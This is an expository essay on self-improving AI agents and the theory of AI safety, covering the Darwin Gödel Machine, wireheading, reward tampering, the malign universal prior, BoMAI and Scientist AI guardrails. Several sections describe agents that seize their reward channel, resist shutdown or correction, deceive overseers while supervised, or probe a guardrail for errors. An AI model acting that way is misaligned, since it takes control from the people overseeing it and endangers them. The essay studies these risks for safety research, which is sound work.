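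After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python software, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The DGM improved its editing tool so that it could view selected lines and replace a piece of text instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to pick the best one.

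The SWE-bench scores are weak evidence of general coding ability. Zhang and colleagues thought the benchmark was probably in language models' training data, and the research organization Epoch AI has since rated it as flawed. The starting agent used the same model, so prior exposure to the benchmark alone wouldn't explain the gain. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Part of that drop is probably due to choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy scores.

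Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad modification made later improvements harder. In the successful run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

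The DGM rewrote the code around the language model but never changed the model itself. Even a 100-character change is one of about 2^800 possible strings of that length, yet the DGM needed to generate only 80 agents. Its search was efficient because training had already made the model good at writing code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) likewise observes that a feasible version of the Gödel machine was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived.

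Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the starting agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run:

| Language model | Starting agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

In the starting agent, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With better tools, it solved three times as many tasks. So better inference doesn't automatically produce a better agent, and the claim that inference is enough needs qualifying. But a theory of reflection would not have supplied the good tools and working methods these agents lacked.

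### Its successors

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the DGM in a line of systems inspired by the Gödel machine. Gödel Agent, an earlier system, modifies its own code while it runs. Later systems include Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the estimated success of all their descendants. Under that rule, an agent that scores 30% but has descendants at 55% could be a better parent than one that scores 40% with descendants at 42%.

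According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The true value is unknown, so the system has to estimate it from the descendants it has already built and tested.

The DGM depends on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding, because changing the agent is a coding task, but an agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into a single editable program. They tested it on predicting which papers machine learning conferences had accepted and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot:

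| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The new system's lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the DGM's gain.

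Zhang and colleagues also gave the original improver 50 attempts to build a better agent for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured the gain as the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's, and the median across five runs was zero. Improvers that had already evolved on paper review and robot rewards achieved substantial gains on the same task. A modern language model may therefore be unable to start improving an agent if the code around it is too simple.

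These results don't show accelerating self-improvement, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that they do. The language models, tasks and evaluation methods stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### AI systems in AI research

According to a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, recursive self-improvement is moving from thought experiments to deployed systems. The workshop's examples include agents that rewrite their own prompts, a far smaller change than the Gödel machine's rewriting of its entire program.

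Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. A chart in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, shows code output per person reaching eight times its earlier level by 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

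These figures show that researchers at both companies use AI heavily, but not how much faster research is going. A team that writes eight times as much code may still wait as long for its experiments to finish. Spending on agents measures cost rather than research progress, and neither company is a neutral judge of its own products.

Outside reporting is more cautious. Der Spiegel (2026) writes that Anthropic's developers must still check the code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. An expert quoted in the article sees the current tools as progress for individual developers but not yet as genuine recursive self-improvement. If an AI can't tell whether what it has made is any good, the process may stop after one round, and the expert considers verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. The DGM could continue past one round because people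 had already written tests for its coding tasks, but an open research question usually has no such tests.

The DGM and Hyperagents experiments have controls that the company figures lack, and both teams made their code public. The experiments are also much smaller, and Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers, so the later paper is not an independent check on the earlier one.

### The case for reflection

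In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement is much older than the current interest in it. His 1987 thesis applied genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs, to itself in order to evolve better versions of the method. In 1994 he proposed a learner that could modify the way it modified itself, with a procedure that pushed it towards changes that increased its reward over time. He says this worked well in challenging experiments, even though computing then cost 100,000 times as much as it does today.

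This history weakens the idea that self-improvement had to wait for language models, because researchers were building programs that changed their own learning methods decades earlier, without a formal solution to the Löbian obstacle. Those programs didn't become general agents, as one would expect if they lacked tractable inference. Schmidhuber links the recent progress to cheaper computing. He is reviewing his own work, so his account of its importance needs independent support.

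Current systems may depend on reflection in a more ordinary way. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* claims that long tasks require an ability it calls "stepping back", which includes noticing that an approach has gone wrong. A programmer who has spent three hours on one file may need to ask whether the bug is in that file at all. An agent that never asks such questions will waste a lot of time, no matter how well it predicts the effect of each edit.

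Researchers have started to train abilities like this directly. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes several such systems. MUSE learns to assess its own competence and uses the assessment to choose a strategy for unfamiliar tasks. SMART learns when it can answer from its own reasoning and when it needs an external tool. Giving an agent its own test logs, as the DGM does, is another example.

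If such self-monitoring is essential, capable systems did not arrive without reflection. But an agent can learn from experience that it often fails at long calculations, so this kind of self-knowledge seems to rely on ordinary inference and leaves the formal problems of reflection unsolved. The 2011 argument therefore holds if "solving reflection" means solving those formal problems, but not if the argument means that an agent needs no knowledge of itself.

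### How far the history supports the argument

The order of events is weak evidence on its own, because far more people worked on learning from data than on formal reflection. The larger field would probably produce results first even if the smaller one were just as promising. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant, Jacob, disputed that reflection was well acknowledged to be an important problem in AI. If few researchers thought it important, its slow progress may be partly due to a lack of effort.

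The experiments with self-improving agents are better evidence, because they show that progress in reflection depended on progress in inference. The DGM needed a trained model before it could propose useful changes to itself, and that model was trained without a Gödel machine. More work on formal reflection might have produced better theorems, but it would not have removed the computation needed to search blindly for the first improvement.

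The evidence doesn't cover agents that redesign their own training, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. An agent that replaced the model it reasons with would have to judge a much deeper change than a new editing tool, and might need some of the theory that current systems have managed without. Nobody has tested the other view from 2011, that solving reflection would make general AI easier to build, because nobody has fully solved it.

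## Is powerful inference dangerous on its own?

Powerful inference is most clearly dangerous when an agent acts on it. A reward-maximizing agent that predicts well enough has a reason to seize control of its reward signal and to stop people from taking it back. A system that only predicts has no such reason, but it may still be dangerous because some of the programs it uses to make predictions could contain reasoning agents with their own aims.

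### Predictors and agents

A predictor such as Solomonoff induction takes in data and returns probabilities, without comparing what would happen if it returned one probability instead of another. An agent such as AIXI does compare what would happen under each of its possible actions.

A system that only outputs predictions can still be an agent if it is trained on outcomes that its predictions influence. Suppose a widely followed system publishes the chance that a bank will collapse this week, and a figure of 95% would frighten customers into withdrawing their money. If the system has learned only from old records, its forecasts had no effect on the cases it learned from. But if its developers keep adjusting it after each published forecast to make it right as often as possible, it may come to publish 95% because doing so brings the bank down.

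### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could change their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They considered four agents, which differ only in what they maximize:

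| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations, if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Replaces its observations with a sequence that is easy to predict |
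| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it constantly, because faked data would teach it nothing about the world outside |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent gets a perfect reward whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and if r is 0.9, it is about 0.91. Better inference makes the problem arise earlier, because a better learner discovers the box sooner.

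Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. The prediction-seeking agent shows that wireheading doesn't require an explicit reward signal. This agent can use Solomonoff induction to make predictions, but it also chooses actions that make those predictions come true. As a result, it ends up no longer observing the world it was supposed to predict.

An agent that retreats into a delusion can still have a reason to defend its hardware. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can alter the agent's code. In their special case, the agent's program either stays intact or turns into a useless one that always sets the reward to 0. A reward maximizer that wireheads gets full reward for as long as its program survives, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box too. Proving that a rewrite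 increases expected utility doesn't help when the agent can fake the utility.

They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments". Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), notes that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The claim about knowledge-seeking is also narrower than the table suggests, since it covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment.

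### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey argued in 2011, in *Learning What to Value*, that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to give an agent human goals. As the LessWrong entry *Value learning* summarizes his case, an agent that maximizes rewards may not maximize what the rewards were supposed to stand for. Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its goal and treats its experience as evidence about it. The agent has a probability for each of many utility functions U, and values an action a as follows:

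value(a) = Σ over histories h of P(h | a) × Σ over U of P(U | h) × U(h)

The agent weights each possible future history by its probability and scores it with the utility functions that it would then think are right. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks its owner is equally likely to want either place. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. If the drone flies to the home without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. Phoning first subtracts 0.1 but tells it where to go, so its expected utility is 0.9. The drone therefore phones, although nobody programmed it to ask questions.

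The weakness is that the drone can influence the evidence. Suppose the office is hard to reach, so a correct delivery there is worth only 0.6. An honest question is now worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. The drone could instead ask a leading question to which its owner always answers "home". If it believes that answer, it expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it asks the leading question. A drone that understood the effect of its own wording would still give "home" a 50% chance after the answer and expect only 0.4. A value learner's honesty therefore depends on how well it judges evidence it produced itself.

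*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a way to keep an agent from wireheading, or tampering with its own reward signal. It writes the observed reward as r = d(u(s)), where u(s) is how good the state of the world really is to the person giving the reward, and d is the effect of the agent's tampering on the signal. An untouched sensor has d(x) = x, and a hacked one can have d(x) = 1 for every x. The agent uses r only as evidence about u, and a constraint based on its own beliefs rules out actions that would corrupt this evidence, so designers don't have to list the forbidden actions. But the constraint can exclude only the tampering that the agent foresees, so an agent with poor inference could still corrupt its evidence by accident.

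### A magic box and a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published a more general argument in 2022, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained it on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He begins by setting aside the problem of describing what people want, imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

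Everything the agent has observed fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera records. If the agent believed the first, it would try to improve the world. But it can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis. Its best plan is then to make sure the camera records a 1 forever.

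This plan has no natural stopping point. If the chance of something disturbing the camera is one in a million, more energy could lower it to one in ten million. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy to guard its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and human meddling.

The argument needs six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

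| Assumption | Where it might fail |
| --- | --- |
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow systems that never need to work out their goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently, one of which Cohen has built in theory |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
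| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions are rich enough to let it take control | An agent in a sealed room |
| It usually beats a weaker opponent in a contest it can win | Other advanced systems that side with people |

Cohen doubts that other advanced systems would help. If they are reward maximizers too, the most capable one could offer to secure everyone's reward if the others don't interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument doesn't cover systems that aren't reward maximizers.

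One of the interviewers suggested that an agent would find it easier to hack its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so the agent would get high reward for a day and then nothing unless it also secured the computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that the prospect of tampering later gives an agent reasons to protect itself and deceive people now, and that it might cooperate only to avoid suspicion. If so, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

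The other interviewer asked whether developers could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the number on it is not its real reward. Cohen supposed they would tell it by pressing a button, and answered that the camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence in the form "reward equals what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Each complication makes that hypothesis longer, and Cohen thinks it is worth finding out whether developers could make it too complex for an agent to consider.

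### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The most basic objection, which Alex Turner makes in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that trained systems do not maximize reward at all. Suppose developers press a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were mostly about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that if it pressed the button, it would be trained to press the button again and leave the trash where it is. Since the robot has come to care about putting trash in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button.

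Turner grants that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever. He thinks this has little practical relevance, because AIXI is defined as a reward maximizer and he knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit. He also rejects the argument that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their goal.

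Cohen replies that a general agent has to learn what counts as success as it goes. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. He says evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system on imagined situations before they occur.

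Neither side has a proof about trained networks. Turner's post addresses methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without explicit planning, and he is less sure about other designs. Cohen's argument is much stronger for agents that search through possible futures for the most reward, as AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW do, because the pursuit of reward is written into the program. For other systems, developers would have to find out what each one has learned to pursue. In both cases, the danger depends on how the system uses its predictions to choose actions, and making the predictions worse would be only a crude way to reduce it.

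### Could the universal prior be malign?

Removing the reward and the actions leaves a predictor. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even a perfect Solomonoff inductor might give deliberately misleading answers, and Mark Xu set out the argument at length in 2020, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It doesn't require the predictor to have any goals. The goals belong to beings inside its hypotheses. Each step has at least one reply that denies it:

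| Step | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and in a few of them reasoning beings evolve. | Evolution takes an enormous number of steps, so these programs lose nearly all their weight if the prior penalizes running time. |
| Some of these beings realize that people elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, and try to influence them. | Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so there is nobody to influence. The beings may also not care about a universe they can never visit. |
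| They find a place in their universe that a short program would read as its output, and they control what appears there. | Groups with different aims would compete for the same place and might cancel one another out. |
| They reproduce the data that a particular user has seen, so that the data never rules out their program. | They would have to pick out one user among countless others and reconstruct the data exactly. |
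| Their program has about as much weight as the honest one, which simulates the user's own universe and reads the user's camera, or more. | The honest program may be far shorter. |
| At an important moment they switch to a false prediction that serves their aims. | The user can rely on the predictor only where a few errors do no lasting harm. |

The comparison of weights is the hardest step to judge. The honest program isn't obviously shorter than the other one, even though the other has to describe a universe whose inhabitants can deceive someone. Those inhabitants add no length once the program has the laws that produce them, while the honest program needs extra length to specify where in our universe the camera is.

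Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of either universe take 300 bits to specify. Locating the camera takes another 250, so the honest program has 550 bits. Reading the manipulators' chosen place takes only 40, so their program has 340. If they divide their effort evenly among 2^170 users, each user's share of the weight is what it would be if the program were 170 bits longer, for an effective total of 510. The manipulators then outweigh the honest program by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. If they have to cover 2^290 users, their total is 630 bits and the honest program outweighs them by a factor of 2^80. Christiano points out that they can ignore every camera that doesn't matter to an important decision, which could make their list much shorter than the list of all possible cameras, though nobody can calculate the length of either list.

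Solomonoff's guarantee still applies. On a sequence without randomness, an honest program of 550 bits limits the predictor to 550 errors, so the manipulators can mislead it at most 550 times. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so it protects someone who makes a long series of small bets much better than someone who makes one large bet. If the bet is that a reactor design is safe, one error could be too many.

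The premises are speculative, and the objection that nobody will ever run Solomonoff induction seems to rule out the literal threat. But that objection doesn't settle whether predictors that people can run have a similar flaw.

### Predictors with limited computation

A speed prior removes most simulated universes. Filan and colleagues' variant penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time, so a simulation that takes 10^60 steps loses about 199 bits. An exact simulation of our universe would incur a similar penalty, so rough, fast models with no inhabitants, such as those that meteorologists use, would outweigh both.

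A program can also contain a reasoner without one having to evolve inside it. For example, training might produce a network that plans internally, because planning helps predict what people will do. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines this possibility. If the network's internal planner had aims of its own, it could predict accurately throughout training and mislead its users later. Tests on familiar cases would not distinguish it from an honest predictor, for the same reason that data couldn't separate the two programs in Christiano's argument.

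Solomonoff induction has a limit on its total errors, but trained predictors lack this guarantee. Li and Teng showed that a network with nearly optimal average loss can fail badly on a sequence whose opening is rare in training. Such a network could therefore make harmful predictions in rare cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that its errors would serve anyone's purposes. An ordinary predictor that has seen too few examples will also fail on rare cases.

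So a weaker form of the worry still applies. Users of a powerful predictor can't infer from its past accuracy that it will be right when the stakes are highest. They can take precautions against such errors without believing in manipulators from other universes.

### BoMAI

Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter tried to keep an agent's strong inference while removing its reason to seek power. Their design, which they described in 2020 in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, is BoMAI, short for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It works in episodes:

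1. A human operator enters a sealed room that contains the agent's computer, and the door closes.
2. The agent displays text, and the operator replies and enters rewards.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximize the reward it will get before the episode ends.
4. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends immediately.

Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave and hire people to protect its computer. The operator would have to open the door first, and no reward counts after that, so BoMAI would gain nothing from the plan. Earlier thought experiments put the AI in a box but left the person talking to it outside, which gave the AI a way to affect the world. BoMAI can still learn from every past episode, because how far ahead an agent cares and how much of its past it can learn from are separate design choices.

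The sealed room isn't enough, because BoMAI has to infer what its reward depends on. Its data may fit "reward is what the computer's memory contains next week" as well as "reward is what the operator enters during the episode". If it adopted the first hypothesis, it would have a reason to influence the outside world. BoMAI's prior therefore penalizes models that use a lot of memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Under that assumption, they prove that with a strong enough penalty, BoMAI eventually settles on a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose.

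A further proof shows that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes to explore. BoMAI hands over to the mentor less often as it has less left to learn.

Neither theorem protects people in the early episodes, before BoMAI has settled on a good model. Safety here also doesn't mean honesty, and Cohen accepts that the agent might win rewards by flattering or manipulating the operator. He considers this a limited harm, since the agent gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving, and developers could keep adjusting the system until its answers were useful. But an operator might still leave with a mistaken design and build it. The episode must also end reliably. Cohen warns that an agent with an hour to earn reward might try to break the clock if it could do so in an hour and a half.

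Both proofs assume ideal inference. BoMAI's algorithm is well defined but intractable, and its designers only hope that, with further analysis, its features could carry over to a practical system. With approximate inference, the agent is still walled in and its reward still stops when the door opens, but there is no longer a proof that it has learned to treat reward this way. If Turner is right that training can instil goals other than reward, a network trained in short episodes might acquire goals that extend beyond them.

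### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as something someone wrote, without assuming that it is true. From a manufacturer's statement that a drug is safe, it could infer something about both the drug and the manufacturer. A model trained to imitate the same text might just learn to repeat the claim.

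Researchers could ask such a system for explanations and ideas for experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail for a separate AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and gives an action a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and gives it a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action.

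Bengio, Cohen and others had studied a more cautious rule in 2024, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The rule acts on the most worrying theory that is plausible enough. In the example, it would use the 30% figure and block the action. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies the same idea to its own choices. It judges every plan by the least favourable of its plausible models, which should discourage it from doing anything radically new.

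The mathematical bounds behind the cautious rule assume that the true theory is among the hypotheses and that the guardrail knows their exact probabilities. Under these assumptions, the true theory stays plausible given enough data, so the worst plausible estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one. Bengio and colleagues propose to approximate the probabilities with a trained neural network. They expect the approximation to improve with more computation, but the bounds don't strictly apply until it is exact.

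This matters more for a guardrail than for an ordinary forecaster, because an agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. A low average error rate is reassuring only if nobody is choosing cases to find errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that submits 50,000 of them can expect five approvals.

People or programs that use a predictor without goals can still have goals of their own. Anyone could ask it which action would be most likely to bring about some result, carry out that action, and repeat the process in a loop. Together, the user and the Scientist AI would form an agent, even though the Scientist AI alone would not be one. Part of the proposal is still useful with approximate inference, because someone has to decide to build that loop, and people can inspect an explicit theory or an estimate of harm before anyone acts on it. The 2025 paper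 is a research plan rather than a report on a working system, so it doesn't establish how accurate such estimates would be.

### Utility under ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) keep AIXI but let its designers replace the reward with a utility function to maximize, which assigns a value to each entire history of actions and observations. They cite the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it, and suggest that a goal users can specify might matter for alignment.

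Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so part of the probability doesn't go to any next observation. AIXI's original definition doesn't address how to interpret this missing probability. It can be read as the agent's chance of dying, or as ignorance, because the hypothesis makes no further predictions and anything could happen next.

Whether an ending is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first step, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If an ending means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If an ending means ignorance, the agent follows Wyeth and Hutter's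 rule and assumes the worst rewards that could still follow. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent assumes it will get 1 per step after an apparent ending. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

Their rule assumes the worst, but only among the rewards that the designers have declared possible. If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, and both interpretations give 2/3 for action 2. If all rewards are negative, an agent that treats missing probability as death may prefer to die, since death stops the losses. Under the other interpretation, it would expect the losses to continue at their worst.

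Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. This condition excludes cases such as a prize that grows slightly every day and that the agent can wait indefinitely to claim. They also prove that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the pessimistic value from below, so stopping early would give an estimate that is too low but never too high. AIXItl likewise requires that its candidate programs never overestimate their value. The result doesn't bound how long a good estimate takes, and it concerns value under the agent's own beliefs.

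None of this guarantees safety, with or without ideal inference, and Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. A utility function over histories does not solve the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had no reward signal, but it still faked its observations because its goal was defined in terms of those observations. Designers could give a low value to histories in which the agent tampers with its camera, but they would have to recognize every form of tampering in advance.

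Hibbard's remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to define utility over the state of the world that the agent infers from its history. An agent that knows it has covered its own camera gains nothing by doing so, because its model still represents the room as dirty. This safeguard depends partly on good inference, since an agent with a poor model might mistakenly conclude that the room is clean because it can no longer see the dirt.

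## Would reflection make an agent safer?

Reflection would probably make an agent's goals more stable, but that makes the agent safer only if the goals are right. If its designers get a goal wrong, an agent that understands itself well has a reason to stop them from correcting the goal.

The respondent who compared reflection with inference in 2011 thought that an AI without a theory of reflection might work, but that its goals would be "harder to understand" and so less likely to be good for people. The worry can cover two things. Such a theory might let designers state a goal precisely and find it inside the finished agent, and it might also keep that goal fixed while the agent rewrites itself. An agent could have one of these properties without the other. For example, it might preserve its goal through a thousand rewrites even though nobody can tell what the goal is.

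### Finding a goal inside an agent

Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent models the world with programs, as AIXI does, nothing in those programs is labelled "atom". The designers have to work out which part of a program represents atoms before the agent can count diamonds. If the agent later switches to a model based on quantum physics, they have to do this again, and the old definition may not match anything in the new model. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. AIXI avoids it because its goal is only to maximize a reward number it receives, which also gives it a reason to seize its reward signal.

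A solution would help people check an agent's goals as well as specify them, because checking that an agent is pursuing diamond also requires finding what represents diamond in its model. Giving the agent a good model of itself doesn't provide the understanding its designers need, because the agent could represent its own goals accurately in a form that nobody else can interpret.

People may not need to understand every component of an AI for it to be safe. In a 2013 conversation (MIRI 2014), Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, asked whether a vision system based on statistical learning would by itself make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was happy to include one if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only supplied beliefs. He was much more nervous about opaque components that choose actions, especially ones that choose how the agent modifies itself.

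His reason was that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. A robot that believes things fall upward will soon make bad predictions, and it can use its undamaged parts to detect the error. If an accident changes a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails, so the robot has no sign that anything is wrong, even though the other nine tenths are intact. Better inference would therefore repair many faults in an agent's beliefs without repairing its goals.

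Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked whether this would still be true of an AI that inferred its goals from evidence. Yudkowsky replied that someone would still have to write the rule for inferring them. He expected writing that rule to be about 10% of the work, and making sure it kept working as the AI improved itself to be the other 90%.

### The case for theory before testing

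Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing alone can't show how a very capable system will behave outside the tests. They cite a 2002 experiment that used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection, to make a circuit that produces a regular signal (an oscillator). The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers considered relevant.

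Soares and Fallenstein want designers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why the system they build should solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but people can start defining the problem before then. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because neither player's next move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies, which gave programmers a standard for judging their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for an agent that is part of its world.

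The chess comparison shows why a precise definition is useful, but it doesn't show that the definition has to exist before anyone builds the system. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that people have often built things before they had a theory of them. They think this is too risky when mistakes could kill people.

Self-modification adds to the risk. Engineers couldn't verify an artificial general the way they might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, because a general has to invent strategies that nobody listed in advance. An agent that builds a smarter successor faces a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such an agent may need something like the formal proofs engineers use for autopilot software, even if it relies on probabilities for most other decisions. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent tries to construct such proofs about a successor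 that reasons as it does.

### Three ways to judge a future self

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next.

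In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and gets rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues consider three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future event with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
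- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that a modified self would act differently.

Suppose the agent currently wins six games out of ten. After the change it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win only one in ten. If a win is worth 1, the next ten games look like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
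| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. The hedonistic agent can do no better, by its own standard, than to switch to a utility function that is always satisfied. It might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't have this goal, but it may wreck itself by accident. Agents whose designers treat them as separate from the world are typically ignorant, and AIXI's trouble with the anvil is similar.

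Every policy the realistic agent later adopts will provably act as well as its first one, judged by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation some probability, so a successor that would do worse after any of them would have a lower expected utility than the original policy, and an optimal agent would not choose it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own behaviour can lead to.

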